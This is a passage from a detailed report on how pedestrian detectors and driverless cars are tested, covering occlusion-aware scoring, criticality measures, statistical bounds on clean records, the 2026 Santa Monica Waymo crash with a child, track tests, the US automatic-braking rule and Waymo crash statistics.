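In 2022, Feifel and colleagues proposed fixing this by sorting the pedestrians before scoring the detector. Their method requires the hand-drawn boxes and a label for every pixel saying what it shows and, if it shows a person, which one. A program uses these to calculate how much of each person is visible and what hides the rest. It then assigns each pedestrian to one of five groups: clearly visible in the foreground, clearly visible in the background, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, or ambiguous because both objects and people hide them.

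The foreground ends at 22 metres. At 30 km/h, that distance allows for 12 metres of braking on a fairly slippery road, 4 metres travelled while the software responds, a margin of 2 metres, and the 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, so a pedestrian 30 metres away would be in the foreground instead of the background.

The method also sorts false alarms by type. A second box around a real pedestrian, or a box of the wrong size, hardly matters because the car has to avoid that person anyway. A "ghost detection", far from any pedestrian, could make the car brake unnecessarily. The revised score is a log-average miss rate for one group of people, calculated at nine levels of ghost detections rather than nine levels of all false alarms.

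The researchers trained 11 copies of each of four detector designs and averaged their scores:

| Detector design | Standard score, reasonable subset | Revised score, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The first design has the best result on both scores, but the order of the other three reverses. Someone choosing by the standard score would rank MDLA-UP-34 second, although it does worst on the clearly visible people nearest the car. The differences are small, since each of the 348 foreground pedestrians accounts for 0.29% of the group, and the confidence intervals of the first and last designs overlap.

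Feifel and colleagues concede that distance measurements would separate the groups better than height in the image does. They tested single images, and it is unclear how much tracking people across frames would make up for a miss. They also left testing of detectors designed for hidden people to future work. Another weakness is that the "foreground" group excludes anyone who is substantially hidden. A child half hidden behind a parked car 10 metres ahead belongs to the group hidden by objects, so a perfect foreground score is no evidence that the detector would find that child.

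### Weighing people by danger

Distance alone is a crude measure of danger, because someone 15 metres away may be walking away from the road. A criticality measure is meant to identify the people whom the car must detect to avoid a dangerous situation, so that testers can give more weight to misses of those people. If detector A misses five people on distant pavements and detector B misses three people in the car's path, B has the lower miss rate but A is safer.

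*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which pedestrians are critical. The rule uses the positions, headings and speeds of the car and the pedestrian to calculate the area each could reach in a set time, with the pedestrian moving at 2.8 metres per second. A pedestrian is critical if the two areas overlap, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

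The output is only "critical" or "not critical", so a tester still has to decide how much more a critical miss should count. The assumed speed also seems low for children. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in two seconds, while the rule allows for only 5.6 metres.

The team tested the rule on simulated crashes, with 161,744 frames and about 5.5 million labelled objects of all kinds. Of the pedestrians the rule marked as critical, 96% were also labelled critical. But it found only 45% of the pedestrians labelled critical, so a safety score based on it would ignore more than half of the misses it should count. Older measures did worse. Time to collision, which divides the distance to an object by the closing speed, found only 3% of these pedestrians. It can give an infinite time for someone who is not yet on a collision course, such as a person about to step off the kerb.

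Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a program to predict criticality for cars, cyclists and pedestrians together. It found 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of the objects it marked were labelled critical. However, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the test data, which makes the program look better than it would on new data. They did not report a separate result for pedestrians.

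The researchers acknowledge that there is no standard definition of criticality and that their labels contain some noise. They created the labels partly by combining three older measures and partly by calculating which objects could reach the car's path. The second method resembles their rule for pedestrians, and this similarity may explain some of the agreement between the rule and the labels.

### Testing the dangerous slices

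In slice testing, testers divide the test data into subsets, such as night scenes or crowds, and count the misses in each. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (2026), by Hüger of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes a procedure for choosing slices and reporting how well the test covers each one.

The procedure starts with a list of dangerous conditions. In Hüger's trial, a language model suggested the conditions, and he reviewed them and kept six that a program could recognise with little computation. For example, the program tagged an image as a night scene if it was dark, and as a possible occlusion if the detector had put a person's box close to a vehicle's. Each condition had a weight based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard people are to detect in it, and how likely good average results are to create false confidence. Possible occlusion had the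 highest weight, 0.23, and motion blur the lowest, 0.05.

The program added up the weights for each image and selected the images with the highest totals. The output consists of these images, the detector's results on them, and a list of the slices with too few images to support a conclusion.

Hüger had the program choose 200 of 1,000 street images, then tested a small version of YOLOv8 on them. In 98.5% of the chosen images, the detector missed at least one pedestrian and at least one danger tag applied. For 200 images chosen at random, the share was 34.0%.

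Much of that gain comes from how success is defined. An image with no danger tag can't count as a success, and 634 of the 1,000 images had none. Even if the detector had missed someone in every tagged image, a random choice would have scored only about 37% on average. The random choice actually scored 34.0%, which implies that the detector missed someone in roughly nine out of ten tagged images. Picking 200 tagged images at random would have scored about 90%, so the weights added little.

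The tags for small, crowded and possibly hidden pedestrians also depend on the detector's own boxes. If the detector misses the only child in a clear daytime image, the image gets no tag and the lowest priority. The procedure therefore favoured images in which the detector had found somebody, and the results show signs of this. The detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians in the supposedly dangerous images but 95.5% in the random ones. Tags based on lidar or human labels would avoid this problem.

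Hüger acknowledges the overlap between the tags and the detector, and says the figures measure how efficiently the procedure finds failures, not how reliable the detector is. He also reports that night scenes and glare remained too rare to judge, with only two of the 1,000 images tagged as night. A conventional test would have included those two images in the average, and a reader might have assumed the result applied at night.

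### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car meets *n* pedestrians and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance is 5% when *pn* is about 3, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but a car that misses 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of producing the same record. A single miss in *n* encounters raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 encounters. The car would then need about 4,700 encounters in total, with no further misses, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

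The bound is much weaker for a subgroup. If 90 of the 3,000 pedestrians were children, detecting all 90 shows only that the miss rate for children is probably below 3 ÷ 90, or 1 in 30. If none of the children was crouching, the test provides no direct evidence about crouching children.

In the foreground test by Feifel and colleagues, 37 of 44 detectors could find all 348 people, but even a perfect result like this proves little. For each of those detectors, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 348, or about 1 in 116. That bound is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same 348 people. A fair test would fix the threshold first and then use new images.

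### Many frames of the same person

The formula requires independent encounters, and successive video frames are not independent. The Caltech dataset has about 350,000 labelled boxes but only about 2,300 different pedestrians, or roughly 152 boxes per person. If a detector found the person in every box, dividing 3 by 350,000 would put the miss rate below 1 in 117,000. Dividing 3 by the number of pedestrians instead would put it below about 1 in 770.

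Statisticians can adjust for this repetition. If a test has *N* boxes, with *k* boxes per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's results in two frames of the same person, then:

effective *n* = *N* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the detector's results on boxes of the same person have a correlation of 0.1, Caltech's 350,000 boxes are equivalent to about 22,000 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 4,600. If the detector always succeeds or always fails on a given person, the correlation is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of people, 2,300. Even these people are not fully independent, since they all appear in two and a half hours of video from one city.

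For a car, it makes more sense to count encounters than frames. One encounter could be one person the car has to detect while it still has room to stop. A car that detects the person in 140 of 152 frames has failed if the 12 missed frames were the ones in which it needed to start braking.

If a company counts encounters by searching its recordings for pedestrians its detector reported, the count leaves out anyone the detector never found, so the record will look clean however many people it missed. To find these people, the company needs reviewers to check a random sample of the recordings, or a sensor that the detector under test does not use.

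### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation can produce encounters that are too rare or too dangerous to collect on the road. A developer can make a simulated child step out from behind a van 10,000 times, at different speeds and in different light, and repeat the test after every software update. The simulator also records exactly where the child was, so every miss can be identified. Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated crashes partly because real accident records list details such as the driver's age and the time of day but not the size and speed of every object.

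A miss in simulation is a useful warning that engineers can investigate with real images, but simulated runs without a miss are much weaker evidence. After 3 million such runs, the formula gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 in a million, but only for the simulated world. Real children may be harder to detect than computer-generated ones because of sensor noise, glare or unusual clothing. The runs can also repeat one another, as video frames do. If all 3 million use the same 50 models of children, the detector has been tested on only 50 different children.

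A simulator also cannot show how often each situation occurs, which can only be learned by observing real streets. The overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates in each situation, weighted by how common the situation is. If the car misses 5% of simulated children who step out from behind a van, and such children make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, they add 1 miss per 20,000 encounters to the overall rate. If they make up 1 in 100, they add 1 miss per 2,000.

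Simulation is more convincing when it uses measurements from real sensors, as the 2023 simulations of altered stop signs did. Developers can also recreate recorded scenes in a simulator and run the detector on both the recordings and the recreations. If the detector misses 5% of the people in the recordings but only 1% in the recreations, the simulated people are too easy to detect, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

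## Can the car stop for a child who runs out from cover?

Even a detector that never missed anyone could not prevent every collision, because a car cannot stop instantly. A child who runs out from between two vehicles may be invisible until she is a few metres from the bumper. Whether the car can still stop depends on how far it travels while reacting and how far it travels while braking:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

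Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. Suppose a computer takes 0.2 seconds to detect a child and apply the brakes, and a human driver takes 1 second. Both then brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

| Speed | Computer, 0.2 s | Human, 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 4.2 m | 9.5 m |
| 17 mph | 5.1 m | 11.2 m |
| 25 mph | 10.0 m | 19.0 m |

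The computer's advantage is large, but it shrinks if the tracker needs more frames to confirm that it has detected a child. At 17 mph, two extra frames add half a metre to the stopping distance.

If the child appears at a distance *d* shorter than the stopping distance, the car hits her at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)), provided it has begun to brake. For a child who appears 4 metres ahead of the computer-driven car, the impact speed is about 3.5 mph from 15 mph, 9.5 mph from 17 mph and 22 mph from 25 mph. Driving at 25 mph instead of 15 mph therefore raises the impact speed by more than 18 mph. Braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount in each metre, so a car loses most of its speed in the last stretch before it stops.

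A better detector can't help with a child who is hidden from the car's sensors. But the car can control its speed before the child appears, so how fast it passes parked or queuing vehicles is a safety decision.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, heading north. The girl got out of the last of five southbound vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way and would have reached the Suburban before it reached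 her, so the Suburban probably hid her.

The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. An early blog post, College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, said that the car was speeding because it was doing 17 mph in the 15 mph zone. The NTSB, however, places the crash outside that zone. It gives no speed for the car inside the zone, so the car may still have exceeded 15 mph there. But a car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have accelerated gently, at less than 1 m/s², and reached 17 mph before it braked.

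NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign instead. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal blame, but children often cross in the wrong place, and a car near a school has to allow for it.

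### Was the car better than a human driver?

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its peer-reviewed model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both speeds are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver.

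Waymo's post does not show the calculation, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed, but the numbers can be checked against each other. If the car reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked at 8 m/s², it would have slowed from 17 to 6 mph over about 4.7 metres, so the girl would have come into view at about that distance. A human driver braking equally hard would have had to start just under half a second after seeing her to hit her at 14 mph. A driver who took a full second to react would have hit her at 17 mph. Waymo therefore seems to have compared its car with a driver who reacts quickly.

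Waymo's claim that the car detected her immediately is harder to check. She came from the car's left and was almost past its right headlight when it hit her. If she emerged 1 metre from the car's left side, she had run about 2.7 metres. That takes about 0.8 seconds at 3.5 metres per second and about 1.1 seconds at 2.5. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need 0.6 seconds to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The faster run leaves the car about 0.2 seconds to react, which fits Waymo's account, but the slower one leaves nearly half a second. Video of the crash could show which speed is closer to hers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

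The larger dispute is about what happened before she came into view. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that Waymo's model, NIEON, compares how a car and an attentive human respond only after a child has appeared, with both approaching at the same speed. He argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down because of the children and stopped vehicles. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, which suggests that judgement can matter more than reaction time.

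If the girl had appeared at the same 4.7 metres, a careful driver with the half-second reaction time implied by Waymo's model would have matched the 6 mph impact from an approach speed of about 13.6 mph, and would have stopped in time from just under 13 mph. A driver with a one-second reaction time would have needed to approach at about 9 mph to match the Waymo car. At the 25 mph limit, either driver would have hit her before braking. Some parents probably do drive past a school queue at 9 mph, but plenty of drivers don't. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco compared Waymo's cars with less careful drivers, pointing out that the cars follow the speed limit while many people in school zones don't.

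So the Waymo car probably did better than a typical driver and worse than a very careful one. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how fast people drive past that queue, which would show how typical each of these drivers is.

Waymo's own figures also imply that its car would have avoided the collision at 15 mph instead of 17. Braking distance is proportional to the change in the square of the speed. That change is 289 − 36 = 253 when braking from 17 to 6 mph, but 225 when braking from 15 mph to a stop. A car at 15 mph also travels less far while reacting, so it would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any reaction time and braking rate, as long as both are the same at the two speeds and the child appears at the same distance. The comparison is made in hindsight, and a car at 15 mph could still hit a child who appeared 3 metres away.

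It is unclear whether the car had already slowed for the school. It was going 8 mph below the limit, but it may have been driving cautiously or still accelerating after the turn. The car's records should contain its planner's target speed. If that was 25 mph, the software had made little allowance for the queue. If it was 17 mph, the software had made some allowance, and the dispute is about whether that was enough.

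NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time, and how the car responded after the impact. In November 2026 The Straits Times mentioned the investigation without reporting an outcome. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. Fleet statistics can't show whether the car was cautious enough. Waymo's cars may crash less often than human drivers overall, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports, and still drive too fast past a school queue.

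### Allowing for people the car cannot see

A planner can treat the edge of every hidden area as a place where a person might appear. It models a child running out from there at an assumed speed and keeps the car slow enough to avoid hitting a real child who did the same.

Suppose the car will pass a row of parked vehicles with a sideways gap *g*, and a hidden child could run straight out at speed *u*. After leaving cover, she reaches the car's path in *g* ÷ *u* seconds. In that time the car, if it doesn't brake, travels *v* × *g* ÷ *u*. If she emerges closer than that, the front of the car has gone by before she gets there. If she emerges farther away than the stopping distance, the car can stop. The danger lies between these two distances, and it disappears if the first is at least as long as the second:

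*v* × *g* ÷ *u* ≥ *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

Dividing by *v* and rearranging gives the highest speed that meets this condition:

*v* ≤ 2 × *a* × (*g* ÷ *u* − *t*)

For a child running at 3 metres per second, with the same reaction time and braking as before, the limits are:

| Gap to the parked vehicles | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 mph |
| 1.5 m | 11 mph |
| 2 m | 17 mph |
| 3 m | 29 mph |

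A planner can often gain more by moving the car away from parked vehicles than by slowing it. Widening the gap from 1.5 to 2 metres raises the limit by about 6 mph. The limit also depends on the assumed running speed, and at 4 metres per second it falls from 17 to 11 mph for a 2-metre gap. The rule covers only collisions with the front of the car, so a child could still run into its side.

No human driver could meet this standard. With a one-second reaction time, the maximum speed under the formula is zero unless the gap exceeds 3 metres. A robotaxi that followed the formula everywhere would drive at 5 mph along any narrow street lined with parked cars, and drivers behind it would soon try to overtake.

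A practical planner therefore has to estimate how likely a hidden child is. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph adds about 6 seconds over 100 metres. Suppose a child runs out once in 10 million passes along an ordinary street but once in 10,000 passes outside a school at drop-off time (both numbers are invented). Slowing on every pass then adds up to nearly two years of delay for each child who runs out on the ordinary street, but only about 17 hours outside the school. The delay outside the school is easy to justify, even though on any particular pass almost certainly no child will run out.

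To make this distinction, the software has to detect signs of danger such as the time of day, a crossing guard, children on the pavement, or people getting out of cars. If a detector labels children as adults, as many of those in the earlier tests did, the car may still avoid the children it detects, but the planner may miss the sign that others could be hidden nearby. A partly visible pedestrian is an even stronger sign, if the detector picks one up.

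Koopman applies the same argument to another crash that month. On 17 January a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car, and the company called the contact "unavoidable". Koopman writes that a driver who saw someone finish parking on a busy shopping street might have expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows whether that happened, because Zoox has not released video.

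Koopman also suggests that Waymo should arguably have kept its cars away from schools, given its trouble with school buses. That would have been simple for a car passing through, but the car in Santa Monica had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. To avoid the area, Waymo would have had to refuse the trip or drop the passenger off some distance away.

### Track tests with dummies

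Independent testers check whether a car brakes for a pedestrian by pulling a dummy into its path on a test track. They mostly test automatic emergency braking, the system in ordinary cars that brakes when the driver has not.

IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes three scenarios. The table shows when and how fast each is run.

| Dummy | Movement | Test speeds | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Runs out, with parked vehicles blocking the view | 12 and 25 mph | Daylight |
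| Adult | Walks across the road | 12 and 25 mph | Dark |
| Adult | Stands near the edge of the lane, facing away | 25 and 37 mph | Dark |

The tests use the child dummy only in daylight and the adult dummies only in the dark. A good rating is therefore weak evidence of how a car would respond to a child running out at night, when pedestrian braking has historically been weakest, or to a pedestrian in reflective clothing, which IIHS tested separately.

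The result of the child test depends on the layout as well as the speed. Vehicle Service Pros' *Latest safety tech on vehicles aims to protect pedestrians* describes IIHS's original version, in which the child dummy ran from behind two vehicles parked on the right and, if the car did not brake, met the centre of its front end. If a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 25 mph, the dummy runs at 3 metres per second and the parked vehicles are 1 metre from the car's side, the dummy comes into view when the car is about 7.3 metres away. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so even with perfect software it would hit the dummy at about 15 mph. With a gap of 2 metres, the dummy comes into view at 11 metres and the car can stop. Results from two tests that both feature "a child from behind parked cars" may therefore not be comparable.

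IIHS originally awarded points for the average reduction in speed over five runs, so a car could earn points and still hit the child. Five runs are also too few to establish reliability, because five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same reasoning the previous section applied to clean records. Track runs vary less than real streets, however, and a car that passes five times will probably pass a sixth under the same conditions.

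European testers have used a similar scenario for years. In Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019), a child runs from behind an obstruction on the kerb side, and the middle of the car's front would hit the child if the car didn't brake. Adults walk out from the same side, timed to be hit at 25% or 75% of the car's width. The 25% version is harder because the adult has only just entered the car's path at impact. The girl in Santa Monica came from the other side, out of a queue of traffic, so she had crossed most of the car's width.

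These tests also fix the car's approach speed so that brakes and sensors can be compared fairly. As a result, a car gets no credit for slowing down as it nears the parked vehicles, which may be the best way to protect the child. A test of caution would let an automated car choose its own speed along a street with parked vehicles and a crossing guard, and record how fast it was going when the dummy came out. It would also need runs in which no child appeared, to check that the car did not drive slowly everywhere.

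### The US braking rule

For most of the past decade, automatic braking in the United States has depended on a voluntary commitment. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their cars and light trucks, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have reached the last target, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The standard is low, since a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The obstacle in these tests is another vehicle, not a pedestrian. A car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 20 mph could qualify if it also slowed by 5 mph in the other test. According to IIHS, many current systems do much better and can typically detect pedestrians.

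NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a legal standard, known as FMVSS 127. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
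- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

The rule requires the brakes to act for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph, but this does not guarantee that the car will stop in time. From 45 mph a car needs about 29 metres to stop, even with a 0.2-second reaction and braking of 8 m/s². If a child ran out 10 metres ahead, the car would still be travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her. The rule includes a test with a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction, and NHTSA corrected an error in that test when it amended the rule in November 2024.

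NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the agency's refusal to make larger changes "disastrous". It argued that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

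On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from the original 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its publication in the Federal Register to comment. NHTSA is asking in particular for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

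In 2024 a senior official at NHTSA called the technology "mature enough to require it in all new cars". The agency now says that it has not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The two statements are partly compatible, because braking that works well at 25 mph in daylight can still fail at 60 mph or in the dark. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also worries that manufacturers could not legally sell cars that fell short.

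Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The group calls the delay unnecessary and finds it baffling that the same department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars. If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year describes a fleet in which every car complies, two model years of non-compliant cars would lead to roughly 720 more deaths over those cars' time on the road. The number would be lower if manufacturers improved their systems before the deadline anyway, as they did under the voluntary commitment.

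Buyers may get some of this information sooner, because NHTSA plans to add pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings. It has also delayed that change, from the 2026 model year to 2027, after carmakers complained that it had not published some of the test procedures (Insurance Journal, 2025).

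## What evidence should be required before deployment

A driverless fleet can injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still have a fault that endangers children. One position is that such a fleet should keep running while the company repairs the fault, because human drivers would otherwise make those trips and injure more people. The opposing position is that the company must stop the affected service until it can show that the fault is gone, regardless of the fleet's average injury rate.

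The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, leans towards the first. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. He told Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video. The most detailed questions from the other side come from Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.

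### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

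| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance could have greatly affected a count as small as seven crashes. The Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.4 crashes. If the expected count of 93 is exact, that interval corresponds to a reduction in pedestrian injury crashes of about 84% to 97%. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, also found a statistically significant reduction for pedestrians over 56.7 million miles.

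But the 93 is an estimate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Finally, it raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

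That last step makes little difference to the result. If Waymo divides the reported crashes by 0.68, removing the correction lowers the expected number from 93 to about 63, and seven crashes would still be an 89% reduction. Other mismatches are harder to quantify. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, for example, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. The baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, since Waymo wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. Careful drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Professional drivers might also be a tougher comparison. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* (2026), quotes and rejects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's for-hire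 fleet. Waymo says no public data on taxis and ride-hailing would allow a verifiable comparison across a wide range of crashes.

### What independent researchers found

Companies must report to NHTSA even scrapes that most drivers would ignore. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurance institute IIHS therefore read company accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including those marked "maybe".

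Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the overall reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. But for pedestrians, the study found one crash where human drivers would have had about four. That ratio is 0.24, with an interval of 0.03 to 1.69, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a substantial increase. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

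Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injuries. About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers every company filing reports with NHTSA, Jang (2026) found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries, since pedestrians are outside the car either way.

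Another weakness is that companies write the crash accounts themselves. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from each account. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Human readers may be better at resisting a company's framing, but Teoh and colleagues relied on similar accounts to decide who struck whom. Their total crash count depends less on these accounts.

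These results can't be transferred to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers, while Cruise had significantly more. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to report their mileage. The results also don't cover every kind of weather. Waymo's data include no appreciable snowfall, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that the company suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road.

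For the dispute about school buses, the most serious limitation of Waymo's comparison is that it includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. None of the illegal passes in Austin and Atlanta involved a collision, so they have no effect on the 93% figure. More illegal passes would not change the figure either, unless a car hit a child.

### How many miles would prove it

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Their paper, *Driving to Safety*, is still a standard reference. Schneier cites it in *AI vs. Human Drivers* for the argument that side-by-side comparisons won't be enough.

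They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3 ÷ *n* bound, with miles in place of encounters, then gives:

*n* = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025, according to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. A comparison that ignores fault has to count this death. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

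The distance required also depends on the human rate used for comparison. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet compared with those drivers would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and Koopman told The New Republic that a billion miles are needed. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, about 11 deaths would be expected over a billion miles, so a fleet could have as many as five and still show at 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

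Child deaths are far rarer. Suppose human drivers in the United States kill 200 child pedestrians a year, which is roughly the right scale, while driving 3.2 trillion miles. That is one death per 16 billion miles, and a self-driving fleet would need to drive 48 billion miles without killing a child to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, driving 48 billion miles would take 240 years.

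Collisions with children near school buses are too rare to wait for, so the evidence has to come from something more frequent, such as illegal passes of stopped buses. Waymo says that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If 3,000 of those encounters involve active signals, a single week without an illegal pass would show that the cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 such buses. A car that stays behind the stop arm can't hit a child crossing beyond it, though the rate of illegal passes doesn't measure how many children the cars would hit.

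### What a software update does to old miles

Waymo's total combines every version of its software. The company defends this by saying that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them up would leave too few for statistical tests. Both points are true, but the second also means that we can learn little about any one version from the data.

If a new version drove 24 million miles in six weeks, it would have on average about eight crashes that injured a pedestrian at the human rate in Waymo's table, and 0.6 at Waymo's own past rate. Six weeks of driving would therefore probably be enough to reveal a version as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers are. But a version with twice Waymo's past risk would average 1.2 crashes instead of 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

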